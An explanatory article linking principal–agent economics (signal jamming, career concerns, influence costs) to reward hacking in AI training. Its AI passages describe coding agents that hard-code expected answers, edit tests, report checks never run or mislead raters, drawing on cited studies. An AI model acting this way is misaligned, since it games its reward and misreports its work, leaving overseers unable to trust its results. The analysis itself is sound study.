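# Influence activities, signal jamming and reward tampering

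## Agents, evaluators and the signals between them

Influence activities, signal jamming and reward tampering are ways of getting a better evaluation by acting on what the evaluator sees, believes or computes. The first two terms come from economics. An influence activity is effort spent trying to sway a decision maker in one's own favour. Economists call the wasted effort, the bad decisions and the losses from prevention "influence costs". Signal jamming is hidden action that shifts evidence to bias the conclusion someone draws from it. In artificial intelligence research, reward tampering means that a trained system raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces the reward.

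Influence activities, signal jamming and reward tampering all arise in what economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to do work but cannot see everything the agent does, and so has to reward the agent on imperfect evidence. Developers who write a reward for an AI system face a closely related problem, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes.

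| Part | Employee seeking promotion | AI coding agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: the party who wants the work done and whose interests define good work | The firm's owners | The company developing the agent |
| Agent: the one who acts | The employee | The coding system |
| Evaluator: whoever or whatever turns evidence into a score, a belief or a decision | Her manager | A test suite, plus a human rater or a model that stands in for one |
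| Signal: the evidence the evaluator uses | Her record of finished projects | Test results, the code, and the agent's own report on it |
| Reward | Promotion and a raise | A number that steers training |

The principal and the evaluator can be the same person, as when an owner manages her own staff. The evaluator can also be many people, as in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), where employers in the labour market watch a manager's output, infer his talent and set his next wage accordingly.

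### Where an AI system's reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm makes behaviour that led to high rewards more frequent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it heats the room when it is cold. This works even if the thermostat doesn't want the reward, and calling something an "incentive" for an AI system means only that doing it would raise the reward.

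When an agent writes code, the reward often comes from unit tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A common rule, according to Lambert, gives 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, while other set-ups give partial credit.

Tests cannot measure whether an explanation is clear or a design is sensible, so developers also train on human ratings, in three steps. They first train a language model to follow instructions. Then people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that later developers followed, used 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000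 for the third.

A reward model, then, takes in a text and puts out one number. Its usual form ties the numbers to choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one answer scores 2 points higher, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. No person needs to look at the answers during the third step. The score is a prediction of what a rater would have preferred, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy" for the real objective.

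### From signal to estimate

How far should an evaluator move on seeing a signal? The standard answer, which Holmstrom uses, starts from what the evaluator believed beforehand. Let the agent's quality be normally distributed with mean 0, so that 0 stands for an average employee, and with precision $h$. Precision is one divided by the variance: high precision means that the evaluator is already fairly sure. The signal $s$ equals quality plus random noise, and the noise has mean 0 and precision $h_e$. The best estimate of quality is the average of the prior mean and the signal, each weighted by its precision:

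$$\text{estimate}=\frac{h\cdot 0+h_e\cdot s}{h+h_e}=\varphi s,\qquad \varphi=\frac{h_e}{h+h_e}.$$

The signal weight φ is how much the estimate rises when the signal rises by one unit. With $h=h_e=1$, it is 0.5. If the employee's record is 2 units above average, her manager should estimate that she is 1 unit above average and attribute the other unit to luck. A more reliable record, with $h_e=3$, raises φ to 0.75. If the manager has known her for years, so that $h=3$ while $h_e$ stays at 1, φ is only 0.25.

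The agent also cares about the stake, $b$, which is what the agent gains when the estimate rises by one unit. Suppose one unit of her manager's good opinion is worth $10,000 to the employee. One more unit of signal is then worth $b\varphi$, or $5,000 at φ = 0.5, and the figure is the same whatever she did to raise the signal. (A constant $b$ is a simplification. A promotion is a yes or a no, and a little more good opinion matters most to someone near the line.)

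The evaluators of an AI system do not carry out this calculation. A reward model has no explicit prior, only a function fitted to the comparisons. The amount its score moves when some feature of the answer changes is a slope that corresponds to φ. Developers can often compute this slope directly from the reward model, which nobody can do with a manager. Bayesian reasoning gives φ a value that suits the noise, whereas a reward model may have a steep slope on a feature that is worth nothing, such as length. With an all-or-nothing suite of ten tests, an extra pass changes the reward only if it is the tenth, which takes the reward from 0 to 1.

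### When the evaluator measures only part of the work

So far we have treated quality as having one dimension, but most work has several. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the case where the evaluator can measure only some of them. Their agent divides effort among tasks at a personal cost $C$, and the principal receives a benefit $B$. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of the signal. In the employee's case, $t_1$ is effort on her own projects, which the manager counts, and $t_2$ is effort on helping colleagues with theirs, which nobody counts. Her reward is a promotion rather than a piece rate, but $b\varphi$ plays the same role as α because each is the agent's gain from one more unit of signal.

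When only the first task leaves a signal, the best rate is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The $C$ terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so effort on one makes effort on the other more burdensome. The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work that it drives out.

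As an example of this trade-off, suppose the employee is risk-neutral, each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the firm, and the employee's cost is $\tfrac12(t_1^2+t_2^2)+\tfrac12 t_1t_2-3(t_1+t_2)$. She then enjoys a moderate amount of both tasks and will do some of each unpaid. The formula gives a best rate of 0.5.

| Rate α | Own projects | Helping colleagues | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
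| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 10.17 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 10.00 |

If the firm pays her the full value of her projects, she and the firm together are no better off than with no bonus. If help were worth 3 a unit instead of 1, the best bonus rate would be −0.5, which would discourage the work the firm can see.

Holmstrom and Milgrom extend the point with the example of a home-repair contractor, where the homeowner can measure punctuality but not care. Suppose that the contractor's hours are interchangeable between the two and that the job is worthless without care. Then any bonus for punctuality leads him to devote all his attention to it, so a fixed wage is best even if he is indifferent to risk. As evidence they point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit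 incentive pay. The model explains this gap by who owns the hard-to-measure value of the restaurant, but the fit with this pattern is hardly a test of the model.

The coding agent's tests cover only certain inputs, and its reward doesn't measure security, readability or performance on inputs that nobody thought to include. If its code returns the right answers for the tested inputs and fails on others, the agent still earns a reward of 1 from a test suite that is working as designed. The same thing happens with the reward model that stands in for a human rater. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) lists, alongside incomplete outcome checks, reward models that give credit for style or length because those features correlated with human approval in the training data.

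Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to such cases. Their AI agent spreads a fixed budget of effort over many dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent gives weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to the principal's real aims. A covered dimension therefore has the effective weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $r_i$ is its weight in the score and $w_i$ its true worth, and an uncovered one has only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. For example, two dimensions might each have a true worth of 1, with λ = 0.5 and a score that gives the covered one a weight of 2. Their effective weights are then 1.5 and 0.5. If effort $e$ produces quality $2\sqrt{e}$ and the budget is 10, the principal would prefer to put 5 into each dimension. The agent instead puts 9 into the covered dimension and 1 into the uncovered one, which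 lowers total quality from 8.94 to 8.

They conclude that any finite evaluation produces the distortion and that no training method removes it. This is true within their model because they assume that uncovered dimensions have no weight in the score and that λ is above zero. The model doesn't determine how large the distortion must be, and with λ near zero the distortion would hardly matter. They go too far in arguing that a single overall score is the worst case because it reduces every dimension to one number. A single score that weighted every dimension as the principal does would direct effort well, so the damage comes from wrong or missing weights.

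### When the agent acts on the evaluator

A second failure can occur even when the evaluator measures everything that matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, in a footnote, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed the answers to statewide tests to her geography students to improve her own performance rating. Their scores were no longer evidence of what they knew. When a teacher instead drops creative writing to drill the skills on the test, her students do have the skills their scores indicate, but the test leaves out too much. A broader test would help with that problem, but it wouldn't help in Greenville if the teacher could get its answers too.

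The employee has the same two routes. She can pick quick projects to raise her project count and let her colleagues struggle, which leaves her record narrow but accurate. Or she can put her name on a colleague's project, keep a failure out of the file, or spend the week before the decision trying to talk her manager into a better opinion of her. Economists usually mean this last activity when they write about politicking in firms.

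The coding agent can raise its score most directly by editing the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experimental setting designed to allow this, where cheating means altering a file and can be detected by comparing the file before and after. When a person gives the score, the agent can report checks it never ran or word its summary so that the rater overlooks a failing case. Even a conscientious rater who follows the instructions exactly may then give bad code a high score because the agent misled him.

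Researchers do not use the names for the two failures consistently. Reward gaming is raising the score without doing the intended task while the evaluator works as built. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explicitly excludes gaming from it. "Reward hacking", the most common term, is looser. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) groups it with gaming, as the exploitation of a badly specified objective, and keeps tampering separate, but *Countdown-Code* uses the term for tampering with a file.

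One workable test is whether the agent would still get the high score if the evaluator and its evidence had been left alone. Code with the expected answers written into it passes untouched tests, so it counts as gaming. An agent that passes only because it edited the tests has changed the evaluator. Flattery is harder to classify. If a reward model scores agreeable answers too highly, an agent that flatters is gaming it. If flattery makes a live rater believe the code is better than it is, the agent has changed the evaluator, even though the words may be identical in both cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) meets a similar difficulty in sorting 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, but acknowledges that its categories overlap.

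The distinction is blurred but still useful, because the remedies differ. When the agent takes the evaluation as given, measuring more of its work helps. Wang and Huang argue that once the agent can degrade the evaluation, adding measurements may be self-defeating, since a capable agent could spoil them faster than the principal adds them. They conjecture that a capability threshold separates the two conditions. An agent with little capacity gains more from real work, but as its capacity grows, the returns to work diminish until manipulation gains it more. They have only a partial argument for this, and they consider only a mild form of manipulation, which covers output that is hard to assess but not changes to the evaluator's code.

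In the updating rule, the employee who doctors her record adds an amount $m$ to the signal, which becomes quality plus noise plus $m$. If her manager believes the record is honest and φ = 0.5, an $m$ of 2 raises the manager's estimate by 1 and brings the employee $10,000 without changing her quality.

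## Signal jamming and career concerns

The employee's $10,000 gain rested on two assumptions: doctoring the record cost her nothing, and her manager did not suspect it. Suppose instead that adding m to the signal costs her m²/2, so that a small embellishment is cheap and a large one is disproportionately expensive. If we count money in units of $10,000, her stake b is 1. Her manager's estimate rises by φm, so she chooses m to maximise

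$$b\varphi m-\tfrac12 m^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m^*=b\varphi.$$

With φ = 0.5 she adds 0.5 to the signal, at a cost of 0.125.

A manager who knows the employee's stake and costs can make the same calculation. The manager then expects the employee to add 0.5, and therefore subtracts 0.5 from the record before estimating quality. This is interpretive adjustment, in which an evaluator discounts a signal for the manipulation it expects. Since the employee did add 0.5, the subtraction leaves quality plus noise, and the estimate is right on average.

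Stopping would leave her worse off, because the manager would still subtract 0.5. The manager's estimate of her would fall by 0.25, and she would save only 0.125. The table shows her net gain in each case, with the average error in the estimate in brackets.

| | Manager expects no manipulation | Manager expects 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| She adds nothing | 0 (no error) | −0.25 (0.25 too low) |
| She adds 0.5 | +0.125 (0.25 too high) | −0.125 (no error) |

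She gains 0.125 by manipulating, whatever the manager expects. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The best outcome would be honest records and a manager who trusts them, but that trust gives her a reason to cheat. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, instead compare it to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. They trace the name "signal jamming" to a 1986 article by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole on predation among firms.

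The left-hand column continues to describe a naive evaluator, who overestimates her by 0.25. The same is true of a reward model that its developers never retrain, because it subtracts nothing for expected manipulation. A sophisticated evaluator subtracts the expected manipulation and avoids this error, but the waste remains because the amount subtracted is a constant that does not affect her choice of m.

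A more reliable record raises φ and increases the waste. If φ rises to 0.75, she adds 0.75 and spends 0.28. Doubling the stake doubles the manipulation and quadruples its cost. Hermalin and Weisbach also review psychological evidence that people give new signals too much weight and prior information too little. An evaluator with that bias encourages more manipulation than a Bayesian one.

The subtraction works only if the evaluator can predict m. Prediction is harder when agents differ in ways the evaluator cannot see, or when an AI system behaves differently under assessment.

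### Holmstrom's model of a career

Holmstrom worked out this logic in 1982, in a paper that a journal republished in 1999. He was testing an argument by the economist Eugene Fama, who held that managers work hard without performance pay because the labour market watches them. In the model, a manager's output in year t is

$$y_t=\eta+a_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where η is talent, a is effort and ε is noise. Nobody knows η at the start, including the manager. This separates signal jamming from signalling, in which people who already know that they are good pay to prove it. Signalling at least gives the evaluator some information, as Stein points out, while jamming gives none.

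Employers cannot tie pay to output by contract. They pay each year's wage in advance, and competition pushes it up to the output they expect, which is estimated talent plus expected effort. A manager with only one year to work would therefore make no effort. If he has more years ahead, extra effort raises his output, employers may attribute the increase to talent, and his later wages rise. Employers know this and subtract the effort they expect from output when they estimate talent, so they are not misled. But a manager who works less than they expect looks less talented than he is.

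These career concerns weaken as employers learn. If the prior and each year's noise have the same precision, the estimate after one year gives that year's output a weight of 1/2. Each year's output has a weight of 1/3 after two years and 1/4 after three. An extra unit of output in year 1 thus adds 1/2 to the second year's wage, 1/3 to the third year's, and so on. Hermalin and Weisbach add these up for a ten-year career, with a dollar next year worth 90 cents now, and get a return of about 1.35 in the first year.

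| Year of career | Return to the manager from one more unit of effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 |

A unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm, so the manager works too much in the first year, about the right amount in the second and too little after that. If effort a costs him a²/2, his effort equals the number in the table and the loss compared with the best level is (1 − a)²/2. In this example, the loss from too little effort in the ninth year is 0.41, far larger than the 0.06 lost to overwork in the first.

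Employers never finish learning if talent itself drifts. Holmstrom lets it change by a random amount each year, and the estimate then settles into a steady pattern in which the old estimate has weight μ and the new signal has weight 1 − μ, which is our φ. Effort settles where

$$\frac{\beta(1-\mu)}{1-\beta\mu}=g'(a).$$

Here β is the present value of a dollar received next year, and g′(a) is the manager's disutility from a little more effort. The left side is the manager's return. One more unit of output raises next year's estimate by 1 − μ, and each year after that, a fraction μ of the previous year's increase remains. Discounting these increases by β and adding them up gives the fraction on the left.

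For example, suppose β is 0.9 and the yearly changes in talent have the same variance as the noise. Then μ is about 0.38 and the return is about 0.85, compared with the efficient value of 1. If the changes in talent have only a hundredth of the noise's variance, μ rises to 0.90 and the return falls to 0.46, because employers take so long to respond that the manager discounts most of the benefit. Only a manager who does not discount (β = 1) gets a return of 1, since the yearly increases then add up to the full unit of output. Fama's conclusion therefore holds only in this special case, which also requires a manager who does not mind risk and output that is linear in talent and effort.

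Young managers may still overwork before the steady state is reached, if employers know less about them at first than they eventually will. Holmstrom cites a 1981 study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham, which suggested that younger workers were more productive than older ones in the same job categories. He concedes that its evidence was not overwhelming.

### Useful effort and pure falsification

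The manager's effort a and the employee's falsification m are algebraically equivalent, although only effort benefits the principal. Each raises the signal one for one at a private cost, and the evaluator subtracts the expected amount from the signal.

Suppose that each unit of m also adds v to the firm's real output. At m = 0.5, the firm gains 0.5v and the employee bears a cost of 0.125. If v is 1, as it is for Holmstrom's manager, their combined gain is 0.375, and a higher m would increase it. If v is 0, they lose 0.125 between them, and the best m is 0. They break even at v = 0.25. The employee's incentive is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from how hard people try to impress an evaluator whether their effort is worthwhile. Holmstrom's example of waste is a student who works hard for grades in a school that teaches nothing useful.

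Most jobs allow both work and falsification. Suppose the cost of each is half the square of its amount. The employee then does bφ of each. If only the work has value, at 1 per unit, the joint surplus is bφ − (bφ)², which is greatest when bφ is 0.5. If the firm could rule out falsification, it would want bφ to be 1. The possibility of falsification therefore halves the optimal strength of incentive, even though the firm is not deceived by any of it.

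### Which risks a manager takes

Career concerns also affect what people choose to work on. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a manager proposes an investment, and employers revise their opinion of him when it succeeds or fails. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that he is talented, and that the project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% under an untalented one. Success raises the 50% to 67%, and failure lowers it to 25%. Since the project has a 60% chance of success, the weighted average of these revised probabilities is 50%, the same as the initial probability.

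No project can be expected to raise a fair evaluator's opinion of the manager. If his future pay is proportional to his reputation, investing makes that pay riskier without raising it on average. A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather report that he found nothing worth doing. He ignores the project's profit, which is what the firm cares about.

Even a risk-neutral manager may reject good projects when he alone can tell how good they are. Suppose an untalented manager succeeds half the time and a talented one succeeds with probability s, which only the manager observes and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firm wants him to invest whenever s exceeds 0.5. If employers assume that he does, they judge his result against the average accepted project, which has an s of 0.75. His reputation then falls on average whenever he invests with s below 0.75, so he rejects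 those projects. Once employers realise this, they judge him against an average s of 0.875, and he rejects everything below that too. His cutoff keeps rising in this way until he makes no investments.

That result is extreme and comes from a stylised example, and Holmstrom lists reasons why real managers might be bolder. Pay may rise steeply at the top, which rewards risking one's reputation. A manager who knows that employers undervalue him may also take risks to prove his ability, in which case taking a risk is itself a sign of talent.

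Hermalin and Weisbach show that a cautious manager's choice between safe and noisy projects depends on whether employers know how noisy each project is. If the prior variance of talent is 1, a project with a noise variance of 1 gives φ = 0.5, and employers' estimate of his talent has a variance of 0.5. A project with a noise variance of 4 gives φ = 0.2 if employers know about the noise, and the variance of the estimate falls to 0.2. He then prefers the noisy project, because employers will attribute a failure mostly to bad luck. But if employers cannot see the noise and keep φ at 0.5, the noisy project raises the variance to 1.25, and he prefers the safest project available even if it earns less.

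### Earnings that investors do not believe

Stein applied the jamming game to the stock market. In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up some of next year's. They might sell an asset too early, cut back on client service, or keep prices high and lose market share. Investors see earnings but not the sacrifice, and they use current earnings to forecast future ones. Managers care about the current share price because they expect to sell some of their shares, perhaps in a takeover.

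Let π be the fraction of shares a manager sells, ρ the discount rate, and φ the amount by which investors raise their forecast of each future year's earnings when this year's rise by one dollar. If c(x) is what the firm loses next year by showing x more now, the manager goes on borrowing until

$$c'(x)=\frac{1+\rho}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\varphi}{\rho}\right).$$

A manager who sells no shares will give up at most 1 + ρ dollars next year to show one more dollar now, which is the efficient limit. Selling shares lets the manager escape part of next year's loss, which is why 1 − π appears in the denominator, and profit from the higher forecast, which is worth φ/ρ per dollar because investors apply it to every future year. With a discount rate of 10%, a tenth of the shares for sale and φ = 0.5, the manager gives up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar now, compared with the efficient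 limit of $1.10. In effect, an investment that investors cannot see has to return 83% before the manager will make it.

Investors know this and subtract the amount by which they expect managers to inflate earnings, so the share price is a correct forecast for a firm whose managers neglect its future. Stein was arguing against Michael Jensen, who thought managers were short-sighted because they held too little stock or misunderstood how the market sets prices. In Stein's model the market works properly, and managers who care more about the share price are more short-sighted.

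A 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella supported Jensen. It found that, outside the oil industry, share prices rose when companies announced more investment, which suggests that a manager who wants a high share price has no reason to cut investment. Stein replies that managers who demand an 83% return announce only projects that meet it, so the announcement is excellent news. The price rise therefore doesn't show whether managers were passing up good projects.

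Jensen also pointed to start-ups, which can have high share prices while they invest heavily and lose money. The reply here relies on φ. Investors do not forecast a biotechnology firm's future from this year's loss, so its managers gain little by shrinking the loss. In the example above, φ = 0.1 would lower the $1.83 to $1.34. A mature company whose earnings predict its future well is under more pressure.

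This makes the theory hard to test, because the investments that managers sacrifice do not show up in the accounts. Stein offers one suggestive case. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, set up a venture arm in 1980 to finance small technology firms. Those firms' losses stayed out of Analog's income statement until 1985, when a new accounting standard brought them in. The venture arm's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while the company's in-house research spending kept growing. The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one company, and venture investment can fall for many reasons.

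### Evidence from a laboratory and from executive pay

Researchers studying real firms rarely know what evaluators believed and cannot measure effort, but in a laboratory they can control the information and record effort directly. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2004) did this in *An experimental test of career concerns*, with 84 people in Bonn, mostly students, over 12 rounds.

In each group of seven, three people played managers and four played firms. In every round the computer gave each manager an ability between 0 and 19, which the manager did not see. The manager then chose an effort between 0 and 19 and paid for it. The firms bid for managers, and a firm that hired one earned the manager's ability minus the wage. Effort added nothing to the firm's earnings, so the experiment tested pure falsification (v = 0). In half the groups the firms saw only the sum of ability and effort. In the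 other half they also saw ability, so managers had nothing to gain from effort.

| | Firms saw only the sum | Firms also saw ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort | 8.13 | 4.19 |
| Share of choices with zero effort | 17% | 46% |
| Rise in wage offer per unit of ability | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Rise in wage offer per unit of effort | 0.39 | −0.02 |

The difference in effort was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Firms that saw only the sum paid about as much for effort as for ability because they could not tell them apart, while firms that saw ability paid nothing for effort. The firms that saw only the sum learned interpretive adjustment during the experiment. They overpaid and lost money in the early rounds, then learned to discount the sum and roughly broke even. When asked afterwards to estimate managers' average effort, they guessed 9.88, somewhat above the true 8.13.

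Average effort of 8.13 overstates the effect of jamming, because managers chose 4.19 on average even when effort was useless. They could not choose less than zero, so every mistake raised that average. The gap of about 4 units between the two averages is the better measure of jamming. When ability is hidden, the theory allows any effort from 0 to 12. It predicts 12 only under an extra assumption about beliefs, which the firms' stated beliefs did not fit.

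An earlier experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Dirk Sliwka had found the opposite. Their managers made less effort in the first period when ability was hidden (3.56) than when it was visible (5.50). But their firms profited from effort and offered a wage before the manager chose how much effort to make. A manager could therefore repay a generous offer, and visible effort showed willingness to do so. Koch and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to this exchange of favours, though neither experiment isolated its effect. If they are right, showing an evaluator more can reduce wasted effort in one workplace and useful effort in another.

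Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, argued that a firm should consider the total incentive from career concerns and the contract combined. Career concerns fade as retirement approaches, so the contract should then tie pay more closely to results. They compared the pay of chief executives at large American corporations with stock-market performance, and found that salary and bonus responded significantly more to performance near the end of a career.

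Hermalin and Weisbach mention a rival explanation, that successful executives gain power over their boards and can extract more pay. They also describe a 1986 study by Murphy in which pay responded most to performance early in an executive's tenure. That fits the learning half of the theory, since a board has most to learn about a newcomer. The two findings can both be true, because a new executive may be close to retirement, but together they make the pattern of executive pay a weak test of the theory.

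Studies disagree on how executives' investment changes near the end of their careers. According to Hermalin and Weisbach, a 1991 study by Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan found that executives at this stage were less inclined to invest in research and development. Murphy and Gibbons, in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected the same, since bonuses reward current earnings and a departing executive will not be there to collect the returns. Instead, they found that spending on research and on advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years, a result they called surprising.

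Fund management gives the best measurements of the stake. A fund that does well attracts new money, on which its managers earn fees, so researchers can calculate what a good result is worth in future income. Hermalin and Weisbach report two such studies. In private equity, this indirect reward was 63% as large as the direct reward from profit shares and the managers' own holdings. In hedge funds it was about three times the direct reward. The multiple was higher for newer hedge funds, at 5.5 in a fund's first year and 3.3 when it was three years old, as expected if investors are still learning how good the managers are. These figures establish that φ and b are large enough to matter and that they decline with experience, but they do not measure how much of the managers' response was better investing and how much was better-looking results.

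## Influence activities and what they cost

In the career models, employers and investors only form an opinion and pay accordingly. A boss inside a firm decides much more, such as who gets a promotion, which division gets money for a new plant and which office closes. The people affected often have information she needs, and they can try to steer her decisions. Influence activities include signal jamming, as well as open lobbying and the hours people spend finding out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them.

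Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that employees care so much about the boss's decisions because changing jobs is costly. If it weren't, an employee who disliked a transfer could leave for an equally good job elsewhere. But she can't do so freely, and employment contracts usually don't compensate people for decisions made after they join, so the transfer leaves her worse off and is worth some of her time to prevent.

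Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the idea in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*. They asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything, since it could apparently let each part run as it did before and step in only where that would help. They answered that the power to step in has costs. Some are the boss's fault, as when she takes bribes, favours a protégé or meddles because she thinks managing means intervening. But influence costs arise even if she is honest and knows when to leave things alone, because others will still try to get her to use her power in their favour.

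### Lost time, worse decisions and costly precautions

Milgrom and Roberts identify three kinds of influence cost. The simplest is lost time. A candidate for promotion may neglect her present work for months while she polishes her credentials for the new post. Even if every credential is genuine, the firm loses the work she would otherwise have done.

Influence can also lead to worse decisions. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the United States Congress, which depends on the military to learn what the military needs. Spending requests reflect rivalry between the services, officers' career ambitions and real concern for national security, and Congress cannot tell these motives apart. Even if it understood everyone's motives, it would still have to guess what they knew.

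The last kind of influence cost is the loss caused by precautions against influence. A firm that expects inflated forecasts may demand a very high return from every project, and so reject some good ones. Promotion by seniority gives people less reason to seek the boss's favour, but it sometimes puts the wrong person in a key job. Some universities make each school rely on its own revenue, which stops the schools from taking money from one another's budgets but also makes it hard to move money to where it is most useful. Milgrom and Roberts include these losses because the organisation would not accept them if influence weren't a problem. A firm with no visible politicking may therefore still have high influence costs.

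*Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* (Schaefer, 1998) models employees who expect a reorganisation and try to shape it in their own favour. These efforts cost more when the firm's prospects are good, which may be why some firms put off reorganising until a crisis.

Milgrom and Roberts illustrate their theory with a takeover. In late 1980 Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had been paying its key people large bonuses tied to production. A Tenneco executive said that the company had to ensure "internal equity" and apply one standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

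Before the takeover, employees in Tenneco's other divisions had nobody to complain to about Houston's bonuses. Afterwards a single head office had authority over everyone's pay, so they could ask for the same treatment. Milgrom and Roberts also suggest that Tenneco's executives saw a chance to cut pay and did not believe Houston's warnings of disaster. Those warnings were right, but they were easy to dismiss because any division would say the same to protect its bonuses. The case shows how influence could ruin a takeover, but it is weak evidence that influence ruined this one, because Milgrom and Roberts inferred the lobbying from the outcome and do not compare Houston's staff losses with those after other takeovers.

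### Why the boss cannot promise to ignore influence

Firms can discourage lobbying by ignoring anyone who lobbies and, if necessary, punishing them. Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms already do this wherever they can. This approach fails when the evidence is worth using even though employees have tried to make it look more favorable.

In the earlier example, the employee with φ = 0.5 spends $1,250 on embellishing her record even though her manager correctly discounts it. Suppose the manager must then choose how senior a job to give her, and that misjudging her quality by $e$ units costs the firm $2,000 × $e^2$. If the manager ignores the record, the error has a variance of 1 and the expected loss is $2,000. Reading the record halves the variance, which reduces the expected loss to $1,000.

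| | Loss from misjudging her | Cost of embellishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects the manager to read the record, and the manager does | $1,000 | $1,250 | $2,250 |
| She expects the manager to ignore the record, and the manager does | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| She expects the manager to ignore the record, but the manager reads it | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The firm and the employee would together be $250 better off if the manager never looked at the record. But by the time the manager decides whether to read it, the employee has either spent the $1,250 on embellishing it or not, and reading it saves the firm $1,000 either way. A manager who is free to read the record will therefore read it. The employee foresees this and embellishes, whatever the manager has promised, so the outcome is the first row of the table.

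Since the manager breaks the promise for the firm's benefit, hiring a more honest or more intelligent manager would not help. But the problem depends on the numbers. If misjudgements were twice as costly, reading the record would be the better policy from the start, and the firm would have no reason to make the promise.

Milgrom and Roberts apply the same argument to promotions. A firm might like to promise the next promotion to its most productive worker, since that would encourage everyone to work hard. But when the post falls vacant, the firm will want whoever seems best qualified, who may be someone else. Workers who expect this will put their effort into qualifications. A contract cannot solve the problem, because it would have to cover every case in which a boss might reasonably want to make an exception. The boss also cannot stop listening to employees, since those with a stake in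 a decision often know the most about it. Milgrom's remedy is to limit the boss's discretion, above all over decisions that matter a lot to employees and little to the firm.

### How control affects the amount of influence

Influence also depends on who has the right to decide. *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) considers two managers who are each affected by the other's choices. One makes the parts for a product, and the other sells it once it is finished. They face two decisions about how to market it, and the right choice depends on what consumers want, which neither manager knows. Given the same evidence, the first manager would put more emphasis on durability and the second on novelty. Δ is the distance between the choices they would make.

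Both managers will see a signal of what consumers want, such as the results of focus groups. Before they see it, each can secretly shift it in his own favour, perhaps by changing the wording of the questions. A shift of $m$ lowers his payoff by $m^2/2$ because it takes time from other work. The loss grows faster than the shift because he gives up his least important work first. Whoever controls a decision subtracts from the signal the shift he expects the other manager to have made, estimates what consumers want and adds his own bias.

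How far will a manager without control go? If a decision is a distance $x$ from his ideal, he loses $kx^2/2$, where $k$ is how much he cares. At a distance of Δ, moving the decision one unit towards him is worth $k\Delta$. The decision moves one for one with the estimate, so if there are $N$ decisions that he does not control, his stake is $b=Nk\Delta$. The earlier result, $m^*=b\varphi$, then gives

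$$m=N\,k\,\Delta\,\varphi.$$

A manager who controls both decisions has no reason to shift the signal, and neither does one who agrees with his colleague.

Suppose $k$ and Δ are both 1 and φ is 0.5. If one manager controls both decisions, the other shifts the signal by 1, at a cost of 0.5. If each controls one decision, each shifts the signal by 0.5 at a cost of 0.125, for a total cost of 0.25. The total shift is 1 in both cases, but dividing control halves the cost. With divided control, each manager gives up only minor tasks, whereas a manager with no control spends so much time on influence that he neglects important ones.

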